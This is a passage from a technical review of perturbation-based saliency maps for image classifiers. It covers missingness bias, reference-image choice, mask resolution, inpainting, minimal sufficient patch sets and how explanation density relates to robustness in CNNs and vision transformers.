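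With half of each image hidden at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's remained spread almost evenly across the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its labels quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones.

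Leaving patches out explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted the patches black for ViT-S too, its bias grew but was still much smaller than ResNet-50's. ResNet-18, VGG-16, InceptionV3 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 all showed the bias. Each test compared one convolutional network with a transformer, so the results don't show which convolutional network has the most bias.

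Missingness bias should make deletion sets smaller and preservation sets larger, as a grey reference that favours one class does. Suppose an image has ten patches that each add 1 point to "dog", while the rival class "crossword puzzle" always has 3.5 points. Changing the label requires hiding seven patches, and keeping it requires leaving four visible. Now suppose each hidden patch is black and adds 0.5 points to "crossword puzzle". Hiding five patches is then enough to change the label, because "dog" has 5 points and "crossword puzzle" has 6. Keeping the label now requires six visible patches.

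The bias can therefore change map density more in a ResNet than in a transformer. But neither the bias nor the choice of grey can by itself explain why Wagner and colleagues saw denser maps for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 under both objectives.

This bias is only partly an artefact. The map misrepresents where the evidence for "dog" lies, but the network does lose the label sooner when something black covers the image. The smaller deletion set therefore correctly indicates that the network is less robust to removal with black patches. The bias depends on training as well as architecture. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, most of the bias disappeared.

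They also made deletion masks for the ordinary ResNet-50 with a version of Meaningful Perturbation that used a black reference image and one mask value per patch. Removing the patches that these masks ranked highest changed the label about as fast as removing random patches. If the marked patches matter no more than random ones, the mask's density is a poor measure of how widely the network's evidence is spread.

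### No neutral reference image

Other colours don't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues got similar results with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but they could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred photographs, so blur also removes less information.

The reference image can also change which parts of the picture a map highlights. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE on ResNet-50 with five supposedly neutral references: black, mid-grey, white, the average colour of the training data and a strongly blurred copy of the image. Changing the reference changed how many people the map highlighted in one photograph and moved the emphasis from a bird's wing to its feet in another. They used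 only images whose maps agreed across repeated runs, so random sampling is an unlikely cause of these differences. Their evidence is a handful of examples from one network and includes no density figures.

Jain and colleagues measured the same kind of instability on a larger scale. They made LIME maps of 10,000 images with eight reference colours and measured how much the top-ranked patches overlapped between each of the 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the overlap was barely higher than for random maps. The lists compared were of equal length, so the low overlap reflects a change in where the marked patches are, not in how many there are.

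The network's prediction for the reference alone can affect density. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested common references on ResNet50V2 and found that the network assigned some of them to a class with high confidence, so it proposes choosing the reference separately for each model. The entropy figures for grey in the four-network comparison also support this, since grey was almost blank for AlexNet but not for GoogLeNet.

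Choosing a separate reference for each network means that the networks receive different images. A shared reference keeps the images the same but may remove more information for one network than for another. A density difference is more convincing if it appears with both kinds of reference.

Blur needs a separate check because a weak blur can leave the probability of the original class well above zero. Brunke and colleagues note that this can happen with the Gaussian blurs 3 or 5 pixels wide used in earlier papers. At a width of 10 pixels, the probability fell to about zero. If one network still assigns the blurred image to its original class and another does not, the first needs little of the original image restored, so its preservation map will be sparse.

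### Random seeds and stopping points

Two runs of the same method on the same network can produce different maps. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 images, with 32,768 masks per run, four times the usual number for ResNet-50. The maps converged for only 389 images. That count depends on their cut-off, which they set at the most common distance between maps from different runs. The cut-off is an absolute distance, so RISE maps from a less confident network, which have smaller values, would meet it more easily.

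In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how such choices affect explanation maps for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each on 1,735 images that all four networks classified correctly. The table gives the average structural similarity between maps of the same image, where 1 means identical.

| What changed between the maps | GoogLeNet | Adversarially trained GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
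|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation: random starting mask | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| LIME: random choice of superpixels to hide | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sliding square: side between 52 and 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding square: side between 5 and 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the optimised masks much more stable. For LIME, the adversarially trained networks did not consistently have more stable maps on two other similarity measures, and for the widest range of square sizes the ordinary ResNet-50 had the more stable maps. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks learned to resist faint changes to pixels, not the removal of whole patches. Blank maps may also partly explain the last row, because two nearly blank maps count as similar. When Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels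 wide on a black background, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps.

These figures describe the stability of the maps, not their density. More direct evidence on density comes from Bansal and colleagues, who varied the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation from 5 to 30. As the radius increased, the ordinary ResNet-50's maps became noisier and sparser, while those of the adversarially trained version became smoother and more concentrated. They judged this by eye, but it suggests that a density comparison between the two networks could depend on the radius.

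When the search stops can also affect the mask. For the adversarially trained networks, the mask settled within about ten steps. For the ordinary ResNet-50, it kept fluctuating. On a photograph of a studio couch, it looked stable at step 209, noisy at step 289, stable again at step 379 and noisy at step 449. Stopping both searches at the default 300 steps would therefore mean comparing a settled mask with one that was still fluctuating.

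Using more images reduces only some of this variation. When Bansal and colleagues averaged insertion scores over the dataset, changing the blur radius moved the average about 17 times as much as changing the random seed, and changing the number of steps moved it 74 times as much as the seed did. Errors from the seed largely cancel across images, but a poorly chosen radius or number of steps can shift the average.

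Several runs per image are still useful, as long as the researcher measures each map's density and then averages the densities. If two runs each mark 10% of the image in different places, their average density is 10%. Averaging the maps first would give a fainter map that covers 20%.

### The shape and softness of the mask

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, found that the formula that turns the network's outputs into a map usually matters less than other parts of the procedure, though many papers present that formula as the main feature of a method. They built more than 300 procedures by combining several ways of dividing the image, choosing which segments to hide, smoothing the mask and computing the map. They tested these on 1,000 ImageNet images with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

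The score is in effect the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, the formulas of RISE, LIME and two other methods scored between 24.0 and 25.8. Starting instead with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything reduced the scores to between 14.7 and 18.8.

The choice of segments and smoothing had a smaller but consistent effect. With RISE's formula, a 7×7 grid with one value per cell scored 15.9 on average. Letting the values fade smoothly between cells raised this to 17.6, and replacing the grid with superpixels raised it to 18.8. Switching among the same four formulas while keeping the segments and smoothing fixed changed the average by at most 1.4 points. The formula mattered more when there were very few masks. With 50 random masks, RISE's formula scored 16.0 and LIME's scored 6.8.

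Like the insertion and deletion scores it combines, this score doesn't measure density. Pihlgren and Främling's results are a reason to use the same segments and smoothing for every network, but they are reported as averages over the three networks, so they don't show whether a particular choice favours one of them.

A coarse mask can make a network that uses thin features seem to need more of the image than one that uses compact features. Suppose one network recognises a fence by its vertical wires, which are 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels apart, and another recognises it by a solid, roughly square gate. Both features cover 10% of the image. If each mask value controls a block of 8×8 pixels, the map of the wires has to cover at least 40% of the image, while the map of the gate covers at most about 13%. Architectures can differ in how much they rely on fine texture, so this effect may not cancel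 out when they are compared.

A very fine mask lets the grid patterns of strided networks through and gives the optimiser more freedom to create adversarial evidence. Jain and colleagues also found that missingness bias was weaker with very large patches. Comparing the networks at two or three mask resolutions would show whether their order depends on the resolution.

### Edges that are not in the photograph

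An optimised mask with no smoothness constraint can draw outlines that aren't in the original image. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, count them with a hallucination score:

$$HS = \frac{\#\big(\text{edges in the explanation} \setminus \text{edges in the image}\big)}{\#\,\text{edges in the image}} .$$

Here the explanation is the masked image, and an edge detector finds the edge pixels in both the explanation and the original photograph. If the photograph has 5,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 1,000 where the photograph has none, the score is 0.2.

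Kolek and colleagues computed the score for 500 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-18. Masks with an unconstrained value for every pixel scored extremely high, and one created an artificial barn in a photograph of a barn. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored close to zero. The results on MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network for phones, were consistent with these.

A smooth mask avoids these edges but has to include whatever lies next to the evidence. Kolek and colleagues' alternative, ShearletX, masks shearlets instead of pixels. Shearlets are small wave patterns of different sizes, positions and directions that together make up the image. Kolek and colleagues proved that in an idealised image of unlimited resolution, masking shearlets cannot create an edge where none existed. On real photographs, ShearletX scored somewhat higher than the smooth masks and far lower than the unconstrained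 ones. In a picture of a child playing a harp, it kept the harp and dropped the child. None of the six methods they compared it with separated the two well.

ShearletX takes about 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for a smooth mask. Researchers also can't directly compare the density of its mask with that of a pixel mask, because each shearlet spreads over many pixels and the share of shearlets kept is therefore not a share of the image's area.

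Invented edges can make a map sparser, because a few well-placed lines may change the score as much as a whole object would. It is not known whether they do this more in some architectures than in others. Kolek and colleagues did not compare the four networks in Wagner and colleagues' study, and they did not test FGVis, whose gradient filter is meant to prevent such edges. The hallucination score could help compare architectures, but an edge detector would probably count the grid in ResNet-50's masks as new edges. ResNet-50 could then get a high score because of its strides, even if the optimiser had invented no object.

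### Painting in realistic content

Several recent papers fill the hidden region with plausible content from a generative model, a technique called inpainting. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) gives the main argument for it, which is that blacking out or blurring a region makes the image unlike the training data, whereas a realistic fill keeps it similar. A fill that looks like grass or sky should also be less likely to make the network predict an unrelated class, such as a crossword puzzle.

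A generative model that fills in the hidden region may put the object back. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), a few pixels left at the border of the hidden region were enough for LaMa, an inpainting network, to reconstruct rose hips. Expanding the hidden region by a few pixels made LaMa paint background instead, and the classifier's confidence then dropped significantly.

Inpainting makes preservation maps sparser and deletion maps denser. If the inpainter can rebuild a dog from one ear, a preservation mask needs to keep only the ear, while a deletion mask has to hide the ear and every other part from which the dog could be rebuilt. Kolek and colleagues avoided inpainting because a mask could delete parts that the classifier needs and the inpainter would restore them. *Back to the Baseline* describes a related problem, in which two explanation methods differed but received identical deletion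 scores because the inpainter reconstructed the same content for both.

Inpainting also works poorly when most of the image is missing. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace the marked patches, with the classifier's second-choice class as the target. It replaces only 10% to 50% of the image, because the generator often just adds another object when more is replaced. The preservation sets that Kelly and colleagues measured covered a quarter of the image or less on average, so testing them this way would mean inpainting at least three quarters.

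A shared inpainter is probably a fairer way to compare architectures than black patches, which put convolutional networks at a particular disadvantage. But the density of the resulting map depends on both the classifier and the inpainter. A network that relies on parts the inpainter easily rebuilds will get a sparser preservation map.

### Scoring maps without hiding anything

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) avoids unnatural images by making very small changes. They raise or lower every pixel value by one brightness step out of 255, in the direction that most increases the network's error. They then undo the changes, starting with the pixels the map ranks as most important, and record how quickly the network's confidence recovers.

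The test of the new score covered five convolutional networks and three datasets, which gave 15 combinations. A random map should always rank last and a simple edge detector second to last. With the new score, both did so in all 15 cases. With the deletion score, the random map ranked last in only two cases and the edge detector second to last in three. In the confidence curves, 97% of the steps went in the expected direction with the new score, compared with 65% for deletion.

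The new score, however, is closer to a measure of adversarial robustness than of robustness to removal. For a change this small, each pixel's effect is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient, so restoring the pixels with the largest gradients first is close to the best possible order. This helps explain why SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, ranked first on all three datasets, with the plain gradient map second. Like the insertion and deletion scores, the new score cannot show whether a map has the right density.

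Nieradzik and colleagues also compared maps from different methods across 1,000 ImageNet images and found an average correlation of 0.48 on ResNet-50 but only 0.22 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Most of these methods use gradients or internal feature maps instead of perturbation, and correlation doesn't measure density. Still, a result from one method seems less likely to hold for another method on ConvNeXt than on ResNet-50.

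### Settings for a fair comparison

Using two measures of density is a useful safeguard only if they can disagree. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, ranked nine explanation methods and three dummy maps on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the Gini index and entropy gave almost the same order. A thresholded share is therefore a better companion to the Gini index than entropy is. A fair comparison of density across networks has to fix:

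- the images and the labels to explain, using only photographs that every network classifies correctly
- the reference image, with each network's confidence on that reference and a second reference as a check
- the way of removing patches, including black patches for transformers if the convolutional networks get them
- the size and shape of the mask's cells and the amount of smoothing
- the number of random masks, or a stopping rule that checks whether the search has settled
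- the number of random seeds per image
- the rule that decides how much evidence is enough, such as keeping the label in first place
- the density measure and its threshold

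## Counting sufficient patches across architectures

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li compared thirteen networks using averages over 5,000 ImageNet photographs instead of judging by eye. They used the same search, patch grid and reference image for every network. The networks differed moderately in how much of an image they needed, and far more in how their confidence fell when part of that evidence was removed.

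### Searching for sufficient patches

Jiang and colleagues counted minimal sufficient explanations (MSEs), which are minimal sets of image patches that keep at least 90% of the full-image confidence. They used the search method from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), which divides the image into a 7×7 grid, so each patch covers about 2% of the image. Testing every combination of the 49 patches would take more than 500 trillion runs of the network, so the method uses beam search, which follows only a few promising combinations at a time.

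The search starts with single patches that rank highly on an existing explanation map. At each step, it adds another highly ranked patch to each set, runs the network on the results and keeps the sets with the highest confidence. A set counts as an explanation once its confidence reaches the 90% threshold. Jiang and colleagues kept five sets at a time and filled the hidden patches with a blurred copy of the image.

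The number of patches an explanation seems to need depends heavily on how thorough the search is. On a VGG network, Shitole and colleagues found an explanation of ten patches or fewer for about 80% of the validation images. With maps from I-GOS or Grad-CAM, ten patches were enough for only about 50%. The network was the same, so the weaker methods made its explanations look larger.

With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues found an average of 1.9 MSEs per image that shared no patches, and 4.5 that shared at most one. They drew the results as structured attention graphs. Each graph has MSEs at the top and branches leading to sets with one patch fewer, and each set is labelled with the network's confidence.

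Jiang and colleagues used these graphs to count patch sets. Their program deletes patches from each MSE one at a time and follows each branch until the network's confidence falls below half its value on the full image. The smaller sets that stay above this threshold are called sub-explanations.

### Compositional and disjunctive networks

The table gives averages per image for seven of the thirteen networks. The newer ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the older one but was trained with more data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Swin-T and DeiT-S are small vision transformers. The distilled DeiT-S was also trained to match the predictions of a convolutional network.

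| Network | MSEs | Patches per MSE | Share of the image | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.17 | 14.6% | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.28 | 14.9% | 297 |
| Newer ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.94 | 12.1% | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.14 | 12.5% | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.01 | 16.3% | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.72 | 15.8% | 2,408 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | 10.2 | 5.77 | 11.8% | 468 |

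Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it builds up its confidence from many parts. Deleting patches from its MSE might lower the confidence from 90% to 80%, 68% and then 55%, so there are many sub-explanations. A disjunctive network's confidence might fall from 90% to 30% after losing one patch, but other small sets of patches would also be sufficient. An OR of separate patch groups is an extreme case. Both kinds of network can tolerate a hidden region, the compositional one because its confidence falls gradually and the disjunctive one because it can use other evidence.

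ConvNeXt-T has both many small MSEs and thousands of sub-explanations. The older convolutional networks have few of either. Across all thirteen networks, the average MSE size varies by a factor of only 1.6, while the number of sub-explanations varies by a factor of 29.

Training alone can change density as much as architecture does. The two ResNet-50s differ by 2.8 percentage points, while the newer one and ConvNeXt-T differ by 0.4. Kelly and colleagues counted smaller sets for ConvNeXt than for ResNets, but here ConvNeXt's sets are not distinctively small compared with those of a ResNet with modern training. They also found that architectures differ in where the sufficient pixels lie.

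The number of MSEs may partly reflect accuracy. In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) found that networks with more distinct sufficient sets tend to be more accurate, across both convolutional networks and transformers. The newer ResNet-50 fits this pattern, as it is 80.0% accurate and the older one is 76.1% accurate. But accuracy doesn't explain all the variation, since two of Jiang and colleagues' transformers, LeViT-256 and Nest-T, are both about 81.5% accurate but average 12.6 and 7.2 MSEs.

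### What inflates the number of sub-explanations

An MSE of six patches has 62 smaller non-empty subsets, and one of twelve has 4,094. If ConvNeXt-T's ten MSEs per image each contained six patches, they would have only about 600 subsets in total, yet its average is 5,360 sub-explanations. Either a minority of images with very large MSEs raise the average, or the program recounts sets that it reaches by more than one branch. The share of each MSE's subsets that stay above the limit would be a cleaner measure.

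The count also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a network with two classes scores the right class 3 points above the other, and deleting each of two patches lowers that lead by 2 points. Its confidence in the right class falls from 95% to 73% after the first deletion and to 27% after the second. Only the first deletion leaves a sub-explanation, because 27% is less than half of 95%. A copy of the network with all scores divided by three always gives the same labels, but its confidence falls from 73% to 58% and then to 42%, so both deletions leave a sub-explanation, even though the second changes the label.

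The choice of reference image also has a large effect. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search on four networks, setting hidden pixels to zero (which they call grey) instead of blurring them.

| Network | MSE size, blur | MSE size, grey | Sub-explanations, blur | Sub-explanations, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14.9% | 15.6% | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 12.5% | 14.2% | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 14.3% | 7,268 | 1,374 |
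| LeViT-256 | 11.2% | 12.9% | 254 | 235 |

ConvNeXt-T has 18 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet-50 with a blurred reference, but only about three times as many with a grey one. Swin-T needs more of the image than ResNet-50 with one reference and less with the other, so even an average over 5,000 images doesn't settle which of the two has denser explanations.

### Swapping the kernel and the normalisation

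To find out what gives ConvNeXt-T so many sub-explanations, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of it with one design choice changed at a time. They shrank its kernels from 7×7 to 3×3, or replaced layer normalisation with either batch normalisation or group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image.

| Version of ConvNeXt-T | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|
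| Original | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| 3×3 kernels, layer normalisation | 6.56 | 3,090 |
| 3×3 kernels, group normalisation | 7.96 | 7,477 |
| 3×3 kernels, batch normalisation | 6.50 | 673 |

The smaller kernels cut the number of sub-explanations by 42%, and batch normalisation cut the remainder by 78%. On Swin-T, the same two steps, with smaller attention windows instead of smaller kernels, gave cuts of 41% and 78%. Swin-T used attention, the operation by which a transformer's patches exchange information, throughout, so the choice between attention and convolution can't explain the drop.

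Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction because it rescales every channel separately. The strongest channels of the last block did stand out more in the versions with batch normalisation, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it. Distillation also affects the number of sub-explanations, since it cut DeiT-S's by about 80% without a change to batch normalisation.

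Batch normalisation barely changed the average MSE, from 6.56 patches to 6.50 (a difference of 0.1% of the image), but most of the sub-explanations disappeared. This matters for the link between density and robustness because it means two networks can need about the same number of patches and still respond very differently when some of them are removed.

Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether the version with batch normalisation also misclassifies more images when parts of them are missing. That would be a better test than comparing more unrelated networks, because the two versions are otherwise almost identical. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether compositional behaviour is good or bad. They suspect that relying on a few local features makes a network easier to attack, but also that a disjunctive network may give steadier predictions when something blocks the view.

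### Testing one network with another network's map

Two networks can need equal shares of an image and still use different parts of it. Jiang and colleagues checked this by cross-testing. They made an iGOS++ map with one network, revealed the pixels to a second network in that map's order, and calculated the insertion score. They rescaled the scores so that 0 corresponds to the second network's average confidence on fully blurred images and 1 to its average on full images.

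| Network that made the map | Score on VGG-19 | Score on ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.95 |

ConvNeXt-T performs well on the regions that matter to VGG-19, but VGG-19 performs much worse on those that matter to ConvNeXt-T. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use.

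The asymmetry could also mean that VGG-19 performs poorly on partly blurred images, whatever they show. It scored between 0.65 and 0.86 on the other networks' maps, while LeViT-256 scored between 0.80 and 0.92. But this can't be the full explanation, because LeViT-256 also scored lower on ConvNeXt-T's maps (0.80) than on VGG-19's (0.88). The scores seem to depend on both the evidence in the maps and the network's tolerance of blur.

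### Removing half of the image at random

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, measured robustness to removal directly. They divided each of the 50,000 validation images into 14×14 patches and blacked out a random half of them. DeiT-S still classified about 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

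Density barely reflects this gap. DeiT-S needs 7.72 patches on average and ResNet-50 needs 7.28. This order fits the idea that denser maps indicate robustness, but the difference of 0.44 patches is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.74 that Jiang and colleagues found across three training runs of DeiT-S. The number of sub-explanations separates the networks much better, at 2,408 for DeiT-S and 297 for ResNet-50.

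ResNet-50 fails with a random half of the image visible, but an MSE keeps 90% of the network's confidence with only 15% visible because the search picks the best 15%. An average MSE covers about 29 patches of the finer 14×14 grid, and a random half of the image has less than a one in 500 million chance of including them all. The MSE search also used blur, which disturbs convolutional networks less than black patches do.

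Black areas seem to account for much of the failure. In another experiment, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 frame. ResNet-50's accuracy was 5%, compared with 63% for DeiT-S. The smaller scale may have contributed, but missing evidence can't be the main problem because the whole scene was still visible.

The gap doesn't depend on black patches lining up with the transformer's own patches, since it remained when Naseer and colleagues shifted the grid and when they blacked out individual pixels. It narrowed considerably with the very large patches of a 4×4 grid, probably because these can hide the entire object.

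Comparing two networks still proves little, because any measure that doesn't produce a tie has an even chance of putting the more robust one first. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S also differ in attention, normalisation and training, and any of these could affect both the sub-explanations and the accuracy. Naseer and colleagues also found that three versions of Swin were more robust than ResNet-50, but Swin differs from ResNet-50 in the same ways, so this isn't independent support for the sub-explanation count.

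Training alone can close most of such a gap. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept a random 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.3% of these pictures correctly, while ResNet-50s trained on such pictures classified 56% correctly. A new way of mixing training images, introduced in *MixPro* (2023), also made DeiT-S, a transformer, more accurate at every level of removal, with no change in architecture.

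The ranking also depends on how the patches are altered. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) compares DeiT and ResNet models trained in the same setting. DeiT made fewer errors than ResNet when patches contained natural corruptions such as noise or blur, but more when an attacker chose the contents of the patch. A count of sufficient patches that predicts accuracy under random removal might therefore rank the models incorrectly under attack.

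### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Small sufficient sets don't have to contain anything a person would recognise. Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of individual pixels that keep a network's confidence above a fixed threshold. Their program repeatedly masks the pixels that seem to matter least until all are masked, then restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

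On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the networks reached 99% confidence with less than 5% of the pixels on average. On ImageNet, an Inception network reached 90% confidence with about 9%. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Four people looked at CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels and classified only 19% correctly.

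Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. They argue that it differs from adversarial evidence because the pixels keep their original values and contain patterns that hold across the dataset. New networks trained only on the 5% subsets were almost as accurate on matching test subsets as ordinary networks were on full images. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the program selected the pixels to support a particular label, so their positions may reveal the label even if their colours do not.

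A sparse map can reflect reliance on a shortcut rather than on the essential part of an object. Adversarial training doesn't necessarily prevent this, since Carter and colleagues found similar subsets for an adversarially trained network.

Two of their experiments give some support to the idea that density goes with robustness. When they hid a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing, ResNet18's sufficient sets grew and its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 75% to 80%. Combining five ResNet18s also enlarged the sets and raised that accuracy to 77%. But the sets may have grown in the first experiment simply because hiding pixels at test time removes part of any selected set, so a larger set is needed to reach the same confidence. In the second, they may have grown because a set has to work for several networks at once.

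Carter and colleagues decline to compare set sizes between architectures because the networks' confidence isn't calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often they are right. Calibrating ResNet18 by dividing all its scores by a constant left every label unchanged but increased the average set from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. (The second average covers fewer images, because fewer still reached 99% confidence.)

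Carter and colleagues also found larger sets for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, the opposite of what Kelly and colleagues found. The studies used different datasets and different tests of sufficiency. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues only required the original label to rank first. Until someone applies both tests to the same networks and images, neither result supports using set size as a general sign of reliability.

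### Differences between training runs

Training the same architecture twice from different random starting weights can change its maps as much as switching to another architecture. One of Carter and colleagues' ResNet18s classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets correctly. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. A comparison of networks needs this kind of control, because a difference between two architectures means little if two copies of one architecture differ just as much.

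In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet18 with similar accuracy on ten ImageNet classes. For each image, they divided the strength of the average map by the variation between copies. A ratio below 1 means the copies' differences are stronger than what they have in common. The ratio was 0.59 for gradient maps, 1.00 for LIME and 2.36 for Grad-CAM. With gradients and LIME, a single map may therefore depend as much on the training run as on what the copies share.

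In a separate comparison, the ratio for gradient maps was almost the same with batch normalisation (0.69) as with instance normalisation (0.70), which rescales each channel within a single image. Normalisation can therefore strongly affect the number of sub-explanations without much changing how repeatable the maps are. Woerl and colleagues left optimised masks to future work, although a first experiment suggested that these masks vary less between runs.

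The same problem occurs in medical imaging. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) independently trained two InceptionV3 networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The two networks' maps differed considerably under every explanation method tested, none of which optimised a mask.

A map can highlight different parts of an image from one training run to the next without highlighting more or less of it, so the average explanation size can be stable even when the maps are not. When Jiang and colleagues trained Swin-T three times, its MSEs averaged 8.20 patches, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. DeiT-S was less consistent, averaging 8.01 patches with a standard deviation of 0.74. It averaged 3,731 sub-explanations (standard deviation 1,257), which even at the low end is far above the 214 for a ResNet-50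 with modern training.

Cross-testing scores need the same control. On Swin-T, maps from VGG-19 scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Swin-T's own maps. Much of that gap could come from differences between training runs, because three runs of Swin-T averaged 0.87 when tested on one another's maps. If that average includes each run's score on its own maps, the average between different runs is lower. Wagner and colleagues used only one trained copy of each network, so they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the training run.

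## Benchmarks of ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training tests the conjecture more directly than comparing unrelated architectures does, because it greatly changes a network's robustness without changing its architecture. If robust networks have recognisably different perturbation maps, the difference should appear between the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network.

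In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of this kind. They applied nine explanation methods to twelve networks: an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of five architectures, plus two ResNet-50s from AdvProp, a procedure that trains on ordinary and adversarial images together. For each architecture, they used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions classified correctly. They left out photographs with more than one marked object or with a box around the object that covered more than half the picture.

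| Architecture | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, adversarially trained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarially trained | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 | 0.41 | 56.6% | 39.8% | 0.18% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 | 0.49 | 69.8% | 50.9% | 0.08% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 76.2% | 56.3% | 0.35% | 36.1% |
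| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 71.9% | 50.4% | 0.01% | 29.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 77.1% | 66.1% | 0.51% | 41.8% |

The attack took seven steps and limited the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the summed squared changes) to 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the image shifts each value by about two brightness levels.

### Where the maps point

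Two of the scores compare each map with the box that people drew around the object. In the pointing game, a map is correct if its highest value lies inside the box. Weakly supervised localisation is stricter, because it draws a second box around the map's high values and requires the overlap between the two boxes to be more than half of the total area they cover.

Nourelahi and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks did significantly better on both scores with gradient-based methods, but found no significant difference with perturbation methods as a group. The table shows their results averaged over the five architectures.

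| Method | Pointing game, ordinary | Pointing game, adversarially trained | Box overlap, ordinary | Box overlap, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 72.5% | 84.2% | 42.2% | 51.9% |
| RISE | 91.8% | 91.1% | 50.9% | 62.6% |
| LIME | 79.5% | 76.5% | 45.9% | 45.1% |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8% | 67.5% | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| Extremal Perturbations | 90.8% | 88.6% | 60.6% | 57.5% |

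The group result combines opposite changes. Under the stricter score, RISE improved on all five architectures after adversarial training, by 12 points on average. Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbations got worse on all five under both scores, although box overlap for Extremal Perturbations on ResNet-50 fell by only 0.1 points.

RISE's gain may come from its mask settings. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned each perturbation method separately for each network on 250 other images. This gave RISE 7×7 masks for the ordinary networks (6×6 for MobileNet-v2) and 3×3 or 4×4 masks for the adversarially trained ones, whose cells were therefore 56 to 75 pixels wide instead of about 32. Coarser masks give broader blobs, which can fill more of the object's box. The AdvProp networks kept the 7×7 masks, and their box overlap with RISE was 48% and 51%, close to the ordinary ResNet-50's 53% and well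 below the adversarially trained ResNet-50's 66%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training differed too.

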